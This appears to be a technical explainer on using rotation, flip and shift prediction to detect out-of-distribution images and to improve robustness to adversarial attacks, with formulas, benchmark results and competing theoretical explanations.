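# Predicting rotations and flips to detect out-of-distribution inputs and resist adversarial attacks

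## Background: unfamiliar inputs, attacked inputs and tasks with free labels

Rotation prediction is a training task for neural networks, the programs used in modern image recognition. A computer rotates a photograph by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees, and the network has to identify the angle. In one sideways photograph from *RotBench*, a test of this skill by Niu, Cho and colleagues (2025), a father seems to be standing up, but the couch behind him is on its end. A viewer who knows how couches normally rest on the floor can work out that he is really lying on his back. Identifying the angle therefore requires recognizing an object and knowing which way up it belongs. The human judges in *RotBench* were right more than 97% of the time on average at every angle, but none of the general-purpose models tested, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, could reliably tell 90 degrees from 270.

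Rotation prediction needs no human labelling, because the program that rotates each photograph also records the angle. Researchers call a task with labels made from the data itself an auxiliary task when they train a model on it alongside the main task or instead of it. They first used rotation prediction to train models on unlabelled photographs. Since 2018 they have also used it to detect images unlike the training data, and since 2019 to make image classifiers harder to attack.

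### Learning from turned, flipped and shifted copies

Gidaris, Singh and Komodakis (2018) proposed the task in *Unsupervised Representation Learning by Predicting Image Rotations*. Their procedure makes four copies of each training image, one for each angle, and labels each copy with its angle. For every copy the network outputs four numbers, one per possible answer. A function called the softmax turns these into probabilities: it raises *e* to the power of each number and divides each result by the sum of all four. The training then penalises the network by the cross-entropy loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the correct answer. For an image $x$, with $R_r(x)$ standing for the copy turned by $r$ degrees, the loss is

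$$L(x) = -\tfrac{1}{4}\sum_{r \in \{0,90,180,270\}} \log p(r \mid R_r(x)).$$

A network that always gives the correct angle a probability of 0.9 has a loss of about 0.11, while one that gives all four angles equal probability has a loss of about 1.39. Training gradually adjusts the network's weights to reduce the average loss.

Gidaris and colleagues argue that a network can hardly predict an image's rotation well without learning to find the objects in it, recognise their type and compare their orientation with the usual one. As evidence, they mapped the activity inside a trained network and found it was strongest around eyes, noses, tails and heads, roughly the same regions as in a network trained with human labels to recognise objects.

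Quarter turns have two practical advantages. People mostly photograph things upright, so the correct answer is usually clear, although Gidaris and colleagues make an exception for pictures that contain only round objects. A computer can also make a quarter turn just by rearranging the pixels. Resizing an image requires computing new pixel values, which leaves faint traces that a network could use to find the answer without learning anything about objects. The team also tried eight angles, in steps of 45 degrees, and the resulting features were slightly worse.

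Training a network to predict how a photograph has been rotated is useful because of the features, or internal measurements, that the network learns. Gidaris and colleagues tested these features on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 60,000 colour images of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes, such as airplane, dog and truck. They trained the early layers on rotations alone, froze them, and used human labels only to train the layers on top. This network classified 91.16% of test images correctly, compared with 92.80% for the same design with all layers trained on labels and 72.50% when the frozen early layers had random weights. When fewer than 1,000 labelled images per class were available, the network with rotation-trained layers was more accurate than the one trained on labels alone.

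A network can also be trained to predict flips and shifts. For a flip, it predicts whether the image is mirrored, and for a shift, it predicts the direction in which the image moved. *Deep Anomaly Detection Using Geometric Transformations* (Golan and El-Yaniv, 2018) combined flips, shifts and rotations in an anomaly detector. Each image could be mirrored or not, shifted by a quarter of its size in either direction or left in place along each axis, and rotated by one of four angles, which gives 2 × 9 × 4 = 72 possible labels. The loss is still cross-entropy, now over 72 classes instead of four, but the network has to learn different features. It can recognise a shift only if the object has a usual place in the frame, and a flip only if something about the object differs between left and right. All these tasks are called transformation prediction.

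The idea is still in use. *A Dialogue between Causal and Traditional Representation Learning* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2026) lists it among the main families of methods for learning features, alongside approaches such as reconstructing an image from a damaged copy. *V-GIFT* (2026) and *SSL-R1* (2026) use the four-way rotation task to train models that handle both images and text, and *Learning from Another Angle* (2026) uses rotations to adjust such a model to a single new input.

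### Two different problems

A classifier trained on cats and dogs can only label a picture of a fox "cat" or "dog", and both are wrong. The fox is an out-of-distribution (OOD) input, or anomaly, meaning that it comes from a different source or class than the training data. This example comes from *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues, 2025), which separates it from a milder case in which a known class looks different, such as a dog in a raincoat against a dark background. Detection research mostly concerns new classes. The benchmark *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) counts a blurry dog as in-distribution, since the classifier should still call it a dog.

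An adversarial example is a familiar input that someone has changed on purpose. For example, an attacker changes the pixels of a cat photograph too slightly for a person to notice, but the classifier labels it "dog". The correct label is still "cat". If the same cat-or-dog classifier is given a fox, neither label is correct, so the best it can do is flag the input. A method may therefore be good at flagging foxes and useless against attacks on cats, or the reverse, and evidence for one ability is not evidence for the other.

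### How researchers measure detection

A detector gives each image an anomaly score, which should be higher the less the image resembles the training data. Some authors instead use a normality score, which should be higher the more the image resembles the training data. Researchers test detectors in two settings.

In one-class detection, the training set contains only one class, which is treated as normal. With CIFAR-10, this usually means ten separate experiments, one per class. For example, a network trains only on horses and is tested on new horses mixed with images from the other nine classes. Multi-class detection starts from a classifier trained on several labelled classes, such as all ten in CIFAR-10, and the anomalies come from other datasets.

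Some anomalies are much harder to spot than others. For a CIFAR-10 classifier, Zhang and colleagues put images from CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet in a "near" group, because they also show specific objects, such as bottles and apples. The "far" group contains handwritten digits, house numbers, textures and scenery. *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) still uses these two groups. The anomalies in one-class tests on CIFAR-10 are also near, since they come from the same collection as the normal images.

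The usual measure of success is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which equals the probability that a random anomaly gets a higher anomaly score than a random normal input. If two anomalies score 0.9 and 0.4 and two normal inputs score 0.6 and 0.1, the anomaly scores higher in three of the four possible pairs (all except 0.4 and 0.6), so the AUROC is 75%. Random guessing gives 50%, and perfect separation gives 100%.

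AUROC doesn't require choosing the score at which a detector flags an input, which is convenient but also limits what a user can learn from it. If one image in a thousand is an anomaly, a detector that catches 95% of anomalies and wrongly flags 5% of normal images will raise about fifty false alarms for each anomaly it catches, and its AUROC can still be well above 90%.

Most new detectors are expected to beat a very simple one, described in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016). It takes the highest probability in a classifier's softmax output, $\max_k p(y=k \mid x)$, and treats a low value as a sign of an anomaly. This probability ranks images quite well, although it is misleading as a measure of confidence. The softmax always divides 100% among the known classes, whatever the input, and its exponentials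 turn small differences into large ones. When a classifier of handwritten digits was given random noise, its top probability averaged 91%. But real digits tended to score higher still, and the AUROC for telling digits from noise was 90%.

*A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) called this maximum-softmax baseline "nontrivial to surpass", and in the CIFAR-10 tests by Zhang and colleagues it reached an AUROC of 88.03% on near anomalies and 90.73% on far ones. It doesn't work for one-class detection, because a softmax over a single class always gives that class 100%. Transformation prediction avoids this problem by using the rotations, flips or shifts applied to the images as classes, even when all the images have the same label.

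### How researchers measure resistance to attack

A defence can only be tested against an attacker with stated limits. The most common limit on images is an $\ell_\infty$ budget, written $\epsilon$, which caps the change to each pixel value. Computers store each colour value of a pixel as a level from 0 to 255. With a budget of 8/255, the attacker may change each value by at most 8 levels, so a value of 120 can become anything from 112 to 128. The attacker may change all the pixels at once.

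The standard way to search within this budget is projected gradient descent (PGD), which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) established as a test in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. The attack needs the gradient of the classifier's loss with respect to the image, that is, a record for every pixel value of whether raising it would make the loss go up or down. One step is

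$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y))\big),$$

where $y$ is the correct label, $\theta$ the network's weights and $\alpha$ the step size. Each pixel value moves by $\alpha$ in the direction that raises the loss. The projection $\Pi$ then pulls any value that has gone over the budget back to its edge. The attacker usually starts from a random point within the budget and repeats the step, often 20 times with steps of about 2 levels.

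An ordinary network can lose all its accuracy under an adversarial attack. *Using Self-Supervised Learning Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues, 2019) reports a CIFAR-10 classifier that was right on 94.8% of clean images and on 0.0% after a PGD attack with a budget of 8/255. The second figure is the robust accuracy, the accuracy on inputs attacked within the budget.

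Adversarial training is the main remedy. Mądry and colleagues write it as a problem with two opposed goals:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big].$$

The inner part of the problem is to find the change $\delta$ that raises the loss on an image the most, and the outer part is to find weights that keep the loss low despite that change. In practice, training runs PGD on each batch of images and then updates the weights on the attacked versions. This is slow because every update requires several attack steps first, and it lowers accuracy on clean images. With a budget of 8 levels, their CIFAR-10 network classified 87.3% of images correctly when they were clean and 45.8% under a 20-step attack. The same design with ordinary training reached 95.2% on clean images.

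Robust accuracy depends on the attack as well as the network. The same adversarially trained network scored 56.1% against a simpler, one-step attack and 50.0% against seven steps of PGD. A stronger attack might reduce accuracy below 45.8%, so any measured value is an upper bound on the true robust accuracy.

Researchers therefore ask for adaptive attacks, which *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) defines as attacks built after a defence is completely specified, with full knowledge of how it works. For example, a defence might reject every image whose rotation the network cannot predict. Plain PGD ignores this check, so its images may well be rejected. An adaptive attacker would search for a change that fools the classifier but keeps the rotation easy to predict. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) includes adaptive attacks in its checklist for testing a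 defence, but running one does not guarantee that it is a strong test. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues broke thirteen published defences whose creators had already tried their own adaptive attacks.

### What is in dispute

Researchers disagree about what a network's success at predicting transformations measures. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that the task depends on shape, since a zebra's stripes may be enough to classify it but not to tell whether it is upside down. On this view, failure to predict the rotation indicates an unfamiliar shape. But a network can also succeed on an unfamiliar image. One trained only on dogs might easily predict the rotation of a cat, because cats also stand on their feet, and the score would then not flag the cat as unfamiliar. Golan and El-Yaniv suggest that their detector works better the harder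 it is for the network to predict the transformations of anomalies.

The signal can also fail on normal images that look much the same after the transformation, such as a tabletop photographed from above and given a quarter turn, or a handwritten 8 that has been mirrored. When Golan and El-Yaniv trained a network on 8s to predict whether the digit was mirrored and used 3s as the anomalies, the AUROC was only 0.646. Training on 3s with 8s as the anomalies gave 0.957. Replacing the flip with a shift raised the AUROC of the detector trained on 8s to 0.919, but it is unclear how to choose the right transformation before knowing what the anomalies will look like.

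It is also uncertain how much of the benefit would remain if an attacker targeted the part of the network that predicts the rotation. They could run PGD using that part's gradients to make an anomaly look normal, or to fool the classifier and the rotation predictor together.

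## The case for scoring anomalies by transformation prediction

Golan and El-Yaniv start with images from a single normal class, such as dogs. They train a classifier to recognise how a program transformed each image, then compare its responses to a new image with its usual responses to dog images.

### Turning one class into 72

Each of the 72 transformations combines a possible flip, a possible shift and a rotation, always in that order:

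$$T = R_k \circ S_{h,w} \circ F_b, \qquad b \in \{0,1\},\quad h,w \in \{-1,0,1\},\quad k \in \{0,1,2,3\}.$$

$F_b$ mirrors the image if $b=1$, $S_{h,w}$ shifts it in the directions given by $h$ and $w$, and $R_k$ rotates it counterclockwise by $k$ quarter turns. The transformations are numbered from $T_0$, which leaves the image unchanged, to $T_{71}$. A shift moves a 32-pixel-wide image by 8 pixels, and the program fills the empty strip this leaves with a reflection of the image.

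Each copy is labelled with the number of its transformation. CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training images per class, so a single normal class yields 360,000 copies. The classifier is a Wide Residual Network, a standard design for image recognition. Three passes through the copies are enough, since they involve about as many weight updates as 200 passes through the original images.

To score a new image $x$, the detector applies all 72 transformations and runs the classifier on each transformed copy. Each run gives a softmax vector $\mathbf{y}(T_i(x))$ with 72 probabilities, one for each transformation. The detector then has to combine these 5,184 numbers into a single score.

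### Combining the answers into a score

The simplest way is to average the probabilities of the correct answers:

$$\hat n(x) = \frac{1}{72}\sum_{i=0}^{71} [\mathbf{y}(T_i(x))]_i .$$

With this simplified score, a low probability for any transformation counts as a sign of an anomaly. Yet some transformations, such as mirroring a handwritten 8, are hard to recognise even on normal images. Golan and El-Yaniv therefore prefer a score that measures whether the whole softmax vector is typical of normal images.

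For this they need a probability distribution over softmax vectors. They use the Dirichlet distribution, a common model for lists of positive numbers that add up to one. Its density is

$$p(\mathbf{y} \mid \boldsymbol\alpha) = \frac{\Gamma(\sum_j \alpha_j)}{\prod_j \Gamma(\alpha_j)} \prod_j y_j^{\alpha_j - 1},$$

where $\Gamma$ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to numbers that aren't whole, and every entry has its own positive parameter $\alpha_j$. The average of entry $j$ is $\alpha_j$ divided by the sum of all the parameters. A larger sum means that the vectors vary less. For example, $\boldsymbol\alpha = (9,1)$ describes a classifier that gives the first of two answers 90% on average, and $(90,10)$ describes one with the same average and much steadier responses.

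Each transformation has its own parameter vector $\boldsymbol\alpha_i$, and the normality score adds up the logarithms of the 72 densities. For one transformation, the logarithm is

$$\log \Gamma\Big(\sum_j [\boldsymbol\alpha_i]_j\Big) - \sum_j \log \Gamma([\boldsymbol\alpha_i]_j) + \sum_j ([\boldsymbol\alpha_i]_j - 1)\log [\mathbf{y}(T_i(x))]_j .$$

The first two terms don't depend on the image, so leaving them out doesn't change the ranking of images. The rest gives the Dirichlet normality score:

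$$n(x) = \sum_{i=0}^{71} (\boldsymbol\alpha_i - 1)\cdot \log \mathbf{y}(T_i(x)).$$

The dot means that matching entries are multiplied and the products added.

Suppose there are only two transformations, with $\boldsymbol\alpha_0 = (9,1)$ and $\boldsymbol\alpha_1 = (1,9)$. Subtracting 1 leaves the weights $(8,0)$ and $(0,8)$, so the score depends only on the probabilities of the correct answers. If the classifier gives the correct answers probabilities of 0.95 and 0.90, the image scores $8(\ln 0.95 + \ln 0.90) \approx -1.25$. If it gives them 0.6 and 0.5, the image scores about $-9.6$ and is rated much less normal. The simplified scores of the same two images are 0.925 and 0.55.

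Both scores rank the images in the same order in this example, but they can disagree. A classifier trained on 8s may usually split its probability evenly between "mirrored" and "not mirrored", which $\boldsymbol\alpha = (5,5)$ would describe. A copy with probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5 then adds $4(\ln 0.5 + \ln 0.5) \approx -5.5$ to the score, and a copy with 0.95 and 0.05 adds about $-12.2$. The confident answer makes the image look less normal even if it is correct, because 8s don't usually produce confident answers. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* says the detector works because the network can't confidently identify the transformations of an anomaly. That explanation fits the simplified score well, but the Dirichlet score can flag any unusual response, including unusual confidence.

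To fit $\boldsymbol\alpha_i$, Golan and El-Yaniv apply $T_i$ to all the normal training images, collect the softmax vectors and look for the parameters that make these vectors most probable. No formula gives the answer directly. They begin with a published approximation and then repeat the update

$$\boldsymbol\alpha_i \leftarrow \Psi^{-1}\Big(\Psi\big(\textstyle\sum_j [\boldsymbol\alpha_i]_j\big) + \bar{\mathbf{l}}_i\Big),$$

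where $\bar{\mathbf{l}}_i$ is the average of $\log \mathbf{y}(T_i(x))$ over the training images and $\Psi$ is the digamma function, the derivative of $\log\Gamma$. The parameters settle when the average log-probabilities that the Dirichlet distribution predicts match the observed ones. No anomalies are needed. The images used for fitting are the same ones that trained the classifier, and Golan and El-Yaniv note that a separate set might work better, presumably because classifiers tend to be more confident on images they have already seen.

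Adding the 72 logarithms treats the 72 softmax vectors as independent, an assumption Golan and El-Yaniv call "typically incorrect". All 72 copies come from the same photograph. If a fence hides half of a dog, the classifier will probably be unsure about many of the copies, and the sum will count the same difficulty repeatedly. The score is therefore not a trustworthy probability, though it may still rank images well.

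The Dirichlet distribution also makes every pair of entries in a softmax vector negatively correlated, so it can't represent two wrong answers that tend to become more probable together. Sghaier, Amayri and Bouguila (2025), in *Dirichlet and Liouville-based normality scores for deep anomaly detection using transformations*, replace it with more flexible distributions, including the generalized Dirichlet and Beta-Liouville, and report higher AUROCs than their baselines. Modeling each vector better doesn't remove the assumption that the 72 vectors are independent.

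### Results with one normal class

Golan and El-Yaniv tested the detector in the one-class setting. They fitted the classifier and the Dirichlet parameters only to training images from the normal class, then tested on every test image in the dataset. For each CIFAR-10 class, the test set has 1,000 normal images and 9,000 anomalies. CIFAR-100 has only 500 training images per class, so they used its 20 superclasses, such as "fish" and "people". They also used Fashion-MNIST, which contains small grey pictures of clothes, shoes and bags, and a set of cat and dog photographs at 64 by 64 pixels.

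The table compares transformation prediction's mean AUROC over all choices of normal class with that of the best of the six rival methods for each collection. A one-class support vector machine (SVM) draws a boundary around the normal training examples. Deep SVDD trains a network to place normal images close to a central point. An autoencoder is a network that compresses an image and then tries to reconstruct it. Another method can use the compressed image as input.

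| Collection | Transformation detector | Best rival | Rival method |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 86.0% | 64.8% | Deep SVDD |
| CIFAR-100 superclasses | 78.7% | 63.1% | one-class SVM on autoencoder features |
| Fashion-MNIST | 93.5% | 92.8% | one-class SVM on raw pixels |
| Cats and dogs | 88.8% | 52.5% | one-class SVM on autoencoder features |

The lead is largest on the cat and dog photographs, where every other method scored close to chance, and it nearly disappears on Fashion-MNIST. At least one other method was ahead in four of the ten Fashion-MNIST classes, and for dresses the SVM on raw pixels scored 94.2%, compared with 89.9% for transformation prediction. However, Golan and El-Yaniv had given the SVMs an unfair advantage by choosing their settings to maximise the AUROC on the test data. The best of the other methods without this advantage, which was based on an image generator,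 reached 88.4%.

AUROC also varied widely between classes, which the averages don't show. On CIFAR-10 it ranged from 72.4% with cats as the normal class to 95.7% with cars. With airplanes, the detector scored 74.7%, slightly below the 74.9% of an SVM on autoencoder features. On a few CIFAR-100 superclasses, it scored not far above chance.

The results look weaker when measured by the area under the precision-recall curve, with normal images as the target. This is roughly the share of truly normal images among those the detector accepts, averaged over different levels of strictness. On CIFAR-10, where one test image in ten is normal, the detector scored 52.7% and the best rival 27.6%. So even a detector with an AUROC of 86% accepts many anomalies when they greatly outnumber normal images. On Fashion-MNIST, the detector scored 67.3%, below a rival's 69.8%.

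### How much the score and the network contribute

Golan and El-Yaniv reported that the simplified score gave results "only slightly worse" than the Dirichlet score. Bergman and Hoshen (2020), in *Classification-Based Anomaly Detection for General Data*, found a larger difference. When they removed the Dirichlet step, the mean AUROC on CIFAR-10 fell from 86.0% to 81.6%. On Fashion-MNIST it fell from 93.5% to 79.8%, well below the SVM on raw pixels. They had first reproduced the published numbers by running the original code with the Dirichlet step, so an error in their copy of the method is unlikely to explain the drop.

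On CIFAR-10, removing the Dirichlet step lowered the AUROC by almost 13 points for cars but raised it slightly for airplanes and birds. On Fashion-MNIST, with sandals as the normal class, the AUROC averaged 93.4% with the step (reported spread 0.9 points) and 58.0% without it (spread 29.4 points). The transformation task alone is therefore enough to beat competing methods on CIFAR-10, but on Fashion-MNIST the detector also needs the Dirichlet step, which models the normal responses to each transformation.

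In *Effective End-to-end Unsupervised Outlier Detection via Inlier Priority of Discriminative Network*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2019) trained a similar detector to recognise 111 operations, including rotations, flips, shifts and rearranged image patches. Their setting was harder in one respect, because the unlabelled training images already included anomalies. When 10% of those images were anomalies, the detector reached an AUROC of 83.5% on CIFAR-10, compared with 55.9% for an autoencoder that flags images it reconstructs badly.

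This gap might exist because the operations gave the detector 111 times as many training images. Wang, Zeng and colleagues checked this by training the autoencoder on the same transformed copies, and its AUROC fell to 54.2%. The difference in networks could also explain the gap. In summarizing the reviews, the area chair noted that the detector used a ten-layer residual network, while the autoencoder used a simpler design with four layers on each side (NeurIPS, 2019), so the comparison can't separate the effect of the task from that of the network.

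Another comparison in the same work partly addresses this objection. Wang, Zeng and colleagues fed features from their trained network to an isolation forest, a standard detector that flags points that a few random splits can separate from the rest. With the same network and training, the AUROC on CIFAR-10 was only 64.0%, almost 20 points lower than when they scored the network's transformation predictions directly. On handwritten digits, the two approaches were nearly equal, at 93.8% and 94.1%. At least on harder images, a powerful network isn't enough by itself, and much of the useful signal is in its transformation predictions.

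The network's answers can be scored without checking whether they are right. Wang, Zeng and colleagues compared three scores: the mean probability of the correct answer, the mean of the highest probability, and the negative entropy, which is high when a softmax vector concentrates on a few answers. Negative entropy gave the best results, by up to 2.3 points, even though it ignores which answer is correct. In these tests, the network's confidence may separate the images better than its accuracy does.

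### The original explanation and the gradient-ascent test

Golan and El-Yaniv explain their results by the features the classifier has to learn. To recognise how an image of a dog was transformed, the classifier must learn prominent geometric features of dogs, some of which are probably unique to dogs. An anomaly lacks those unique features, so the classifier responds to it differently. The method also requires that the classifier can recognise the transformations of normal images, as their experiments with mirrored digits showed.

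To see what a high-scoring image looks like, they also trained a classifier on handwritten 3s with a few geometric transformations, then used gradient ascent to change the pixels of a 0 so that its simplified score rose. As in PGD, each step changed the image rather than the network's weights. After 200 steps, the 0 looked something like a 3. Images that started as 3s hardly changed.

This is a good reason to think the classifier had learned something about the shape of a 3. If it had relied only on cues that all digits share, such as the position of the ink in the frame, there would have been no reason for the 0 to turn into a 3. But the evidence is a few pictures of simple digits, judged by eye. It also shows only that one path to a high score ends near the normal class. Images that don't resemble a 3 could score just as high, and a search that starts from a 0 might never find them.

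In their conclusion, Golan and El-Yaniv wrote that it was important to develop a theory to justify using geometric transformations. Such a theory would have to explain how a network behaves on images unlike any it has seen, which is harder than explaining why it does well on familiar ones.

### Later attempts at a theory

Bergman and Hoshen describe the ideal classifier with Bayes' rule. Let $X_m$ be the set of all normal images after transformation $m$, for example all dogs turned by 90 degrees. The training set contains each transformation equally often, so the probability that the classifier should give to the correct answer is

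$$P(m \mid T_m(x)) = \frac{P(T_m(x) \in X_m)}{\sum_{m'} P(T_m(x) \in X_{m'})}.$$

For a normal image, the transformed copy belongs to $X_m$, and the fraction is large as long as the sets don't overlap much. An anomaly lies outside the normal set. If the transformation never maps two different images to the same result, the transformed anomaly lies outside $X_m$ too, so the numerator should be zero.

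But the other sets don't contain the anomaly either, so the denominator is also zero and the formula is undefined, though a softmax still outputs a probability. Bergman and Hoshen conclude that the classifier is valid only for the kind of images in its training set and that its scores on anomalies will have very high variance.

An anomaly can score as high as a normal image. Suppose a network trained on dogs receives an upright cat. The cat matches upright dogs very poorly, with a value of $10^{-6}$, and matches dogs in each of the three other positions even worse, with a value of $10^{-8}$. The formula gives "upright" a probability of $10^{-6}/(10^{-6} + 3\times 10^{-8})$, or about 97%. A real dog with values of 0.1 and 0.001 gets the same probability, because dividing by the sum removes the overall size of the values, which is what distinguishes the cat from the dog. Bayes' rule therefore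 explains why normal images should score high, but not why anomalies should score low.

One remedy is outlier exposure, which trains the detector on a large set of stand-in anomalies. The classifier can then learn to give every transformation the same probability on images that aren't normal. But this requires a suitable set of images, and the original detector did well without one.

Wang, Zeng and colleagues offer a different explanation, which they call inlier priority. When normal images greatly outnumber anomalies in the training set, they also dominate the weight updates. For a simple network with one hidden layer and random starting weights, they derive

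$$\frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|g_{\text{in}}\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|g_{\text{out}}\|^2} \approx \frac{N_{\text{in}}^2}{N_{\text{out}}^2},$$

where $g_{\text{in}}$ and $g_{\text{out}}$ are the total gradients from the normal images and the anomalies, and $N_{\text{in}}$ and $N_{\text{out}}$ are their numbers. With 10% anomalies, the normal images pull about nine times as hard on the weights. For larger networks, they measured how much each update helped each image, and found that the updates increasingly favoured normal images as training went on.

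The reviewers liked the detector more than the derivation. In one of the reviews published by NeurIPS (2019), the reviewer calls the derivation's assumptions "strong and impractical" and its conclusion trivial, since a larger group contributes a larger total. The reviewer adds that a big network may fit the anomalies later, once it has little left to learn from the normal images. The area chair's summary notes that an autoencoder should benefit from the same majority effect, although it performs much worse. Wang, Zeng and colleagues argue that the effect is weaker in an autoencoder because it has to reproduce different pixels for every normal image, while the transformation task has the same few answers for all images.

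Inlier priority can't explain Golan and El-Yaniv's results, whatever its merits for mixed data. Their training sets contained no anomalies, so nothing competed with the normal images for influence over the weights. The network was first given anomalies during testing, and the theory doesn't cover how it should respond to them.

*Neural Transformation Learning for Deep Anomaly Detection Beyond Images* (Qiu, Pfrommer and colleagues, 2021) shows how a classifier can predict transformations successfully without detecting anomalies. The transformations in this paper are learned, for data such as medical time series where no one knows which transformations to use. Suppose that transformation $k$ discards its input and always returns a fixed pattern that identifies $k$. The classifier can then recognise the transformation perfectly, and its loss approaches the minimum as it becomes more confident.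 The loss is the same for normal and abnormal data because the input doesn't affect the pattern.

Rotations, flips and shifts keep most or all of the image, so this extreme case doesn't apply to Golan and El-Yaniv's detector, but a milder version could. If a program filled the empty strip after a shift with black, the network could predict the direction of the shift from the strip, whether the image showed a dog or a truck. A NeurIPS reviewer raised this possibility for the detector with 111 operations. Filling the strip with a reflection, as Golan and El-Yaniv do, makes the cue less obvious, though the network might still detect the mirrored edge. A low training loss therefore doesn't guarantee that the network has learned anything specific to the normal class.

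In *Fine-grained anomaly detection via multi-task self-supervision*, Jézéquel, Vu and colleagues (2021) turn this concern into a rule of thumb that a useful task should be learnable from normal images but hard enough to require features specific to them. If a network learns the task almost at once, it has probably used generic features that anomalies also have, so it will do well on anomalies too. If it can't learn the task even on normal images, its answers are close to random and the score is unpredictable.

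They checked the rule by tracking the network's accuracy on normal and abnormal images early in training. On CIFAR-10, rotation prediction was better suited to detection than predicting vertical shifts, which the network soon learned to do on anomalies as well. Rotation prediction also failed when photographs of one bird species were the normal class and other species were the anomalies. All the birds have the same general shape, so the features that show which way up one species is also work for the others. In the same work, a new implementation of the 72-transformation detector scored 92.6% on Fashion-MNIST but only 66.6% on the birds, below the 76.3% of a one-class SVM.

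This account fits the results better than the others, and it agrees with Golan and El-Yaniv's expectation about hard-to-recognise anomalies. Its weakness is that measuring the difference in accuracy requires examples of the anomalies, so it can explain afterwards why a detector worked but can't guarantee in advance that the detector will work on anomalies no one has collected. *Unveiling the Unseen* (2023), a survey of explainable anomaly detection, still found few works that clearly explain why such tasks help, and it named the difference in performance between normal and abnormal samples as the main difficulty.

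The most developed theory since then is that of Wang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Role of Equivariance in Self-supervised Learning*. They ask why predicting a random rotation teaches a network anything about classes, given that the angle $A$ has nothing to do with the class $C$. Their answer is an effect that statisticians call explaining away. Rain and a damaged road may be unrelated, but once an accident has happened, learning that it rained makes the damaged road a less likely cause. Class and angle are linked in the same way once the rotated image $X$ is known, because both helped to produce it. The strength of the link is

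$$I(A;C \mid X) = H(A \mid X) - H(A \mid X, C),$$

where $H$ measures uncertainty. The formula gives the amount by which knowing the class would reduce the remaining uncertainty about the angle. Wang, Hu and colleagues prove that it is almost always greater than zero under their model of how images arise, so a network can improve its rotation predictions by learning to recognise classes.

They tested this on a network that predicts rotations. Its rotation accuracy rose slightly when they also trained it to recognise classes, and fell by more when they trained it to remove class information from its features. The theory also accounts for differences between tasks. On CIFAR-10, a simple classifier identified more than 60% of images correctly using features learned from rotations or vertical flips. With features learned from horizontal flips, it did hardly better than the 34% it achieved with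 features from a network with random weights.

For one-class detection, however, the central quantity, $I(A;C \mid X)$, is zero. If every training image is a dog, knowing the class adds no information, so $H(A \mid X, C)$ equals $H(A \mid X)$. If $C$ stood for something finer, such as the dog's breed or pose, the network might benefit from learning about it. But the theorem would still describe only what the network learns from dogs, not how it responds to a cat.

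The theory is more promising for a network trained on several classes. If such a network uses an object's class to predict the angle, it should have more trouble with an object from a class it wasn't trained on. But when Wang, Hu and colleagues suppressed the class information in their experiment, the network could still predict rotations to some extent. They attribute this partly to features such as colour and texture, which an object from an unfamiliar class can also have.

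## The case for adding a rotation head to a classifier

Users of a multi-class image classifier may want it to flag unfamiliar images while still classifying familiar ones. In a side experiment, Golan and El-Yaniv gave one network two output layers, one for the ten classes of CIFAR-10 and one for the transformations, and trained both together. At test time they scored each image using only the transformation layer. With photographs from Tiny ImageNet as the anomalies, the AUROC was 95.7%, compared with 92.1% for ODIN. ODIN refines the maximum-softmax baseline by flattening the softmax and shifting each pixel slightly in the direction that raises the top probability, which tends to rise more for familiar images than for unfamiliar ones.

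This network does not use the classifier's confidence at test time, although confidence is a fair anomaly score by itself. Hendrycks and colleagues used a network with a rotation head, an extra output layer that predicts rotations, and based their anomaly score on both this head and the classifier.

### Training and scoring with two heads

The network first reduces an image to a list of features in its next-to-last layer. The class head turns these features into ten probabilities, and the rotation head turns them into four. During training, the class head learns from the upright image $x$ and its label $y$, while the rotation head learns from four copies of $x$, one at each angle. The joint loss is

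$$L(x,y) = -\log p(y \mid x) + \lambda\, L_{\text{rot}}(x).$$

$L_{\text{rot}}$ is the rotation loss of Gidaris and colleagues, and $\lambda$ sets its weight. Hendrycks and colleagues used $\lambda = 0.5$ in their experiments on adversarial attacks and wrong labels. Both loss terms adjust the shared layers, so training the network to predict rotations can also change how the class head responds to an unfamiliar image. The extra task didn't reduce accuracy on clean images. In their tests on blurred and noisy images, the network with a rotation head classified 95.5% of the clean CIFAR-10 images correctly, compared with 94.7% for the network without one.

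To score a new image, the detector runs the class head on it, then rotates it to all four angles and measures the loss of the rotation head. Hendrycks and colleagues write the score as

$$\mathrm{KL}[U \,\|\, p(y \mid x)] + L_{\text{rot}}(x).$$

The first term is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which here measures how far the class probabilities are from an even split $U$. With $K$ classes it equals

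$$\mathrm{KL}[U \,\|\, p] = -\log K - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \log p(k \mid x).$$

The divergence is zero when all the classes are equally probable, and it grows as the classifier becomes more confident. The rotation loss grows as the rotation head's predictions get worse. A familiar image should therefore have a high divergence and a low rotation loss, and an unfamiliar image the reverse. If the detector adds the two numbers, these differences tend to offset each other.

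Suppose that a photograph of a horse gets a probability of 91% for "horse" and 1% for each of the other nine classes, and that the rotation head gives every correct angle 90%. The divergence is about 1.85 and the rotation loss about 0.11. An unfamiliar image gets 37% for one class and 7% for each of the others, and the rotation head gives all four angles the same probability, so the two numbers are 0.19 and 1.39. The sum is 1.96 for the horse and 1.58 for the unfamiliar image, which would make the horse the likelier anomaly. The order is right if the detector subtracts the divergence:

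$$A(x) = L_{\text{rot}}(x) - \mathrm{KL}[U \,\|\, p(y \mid x)].$$

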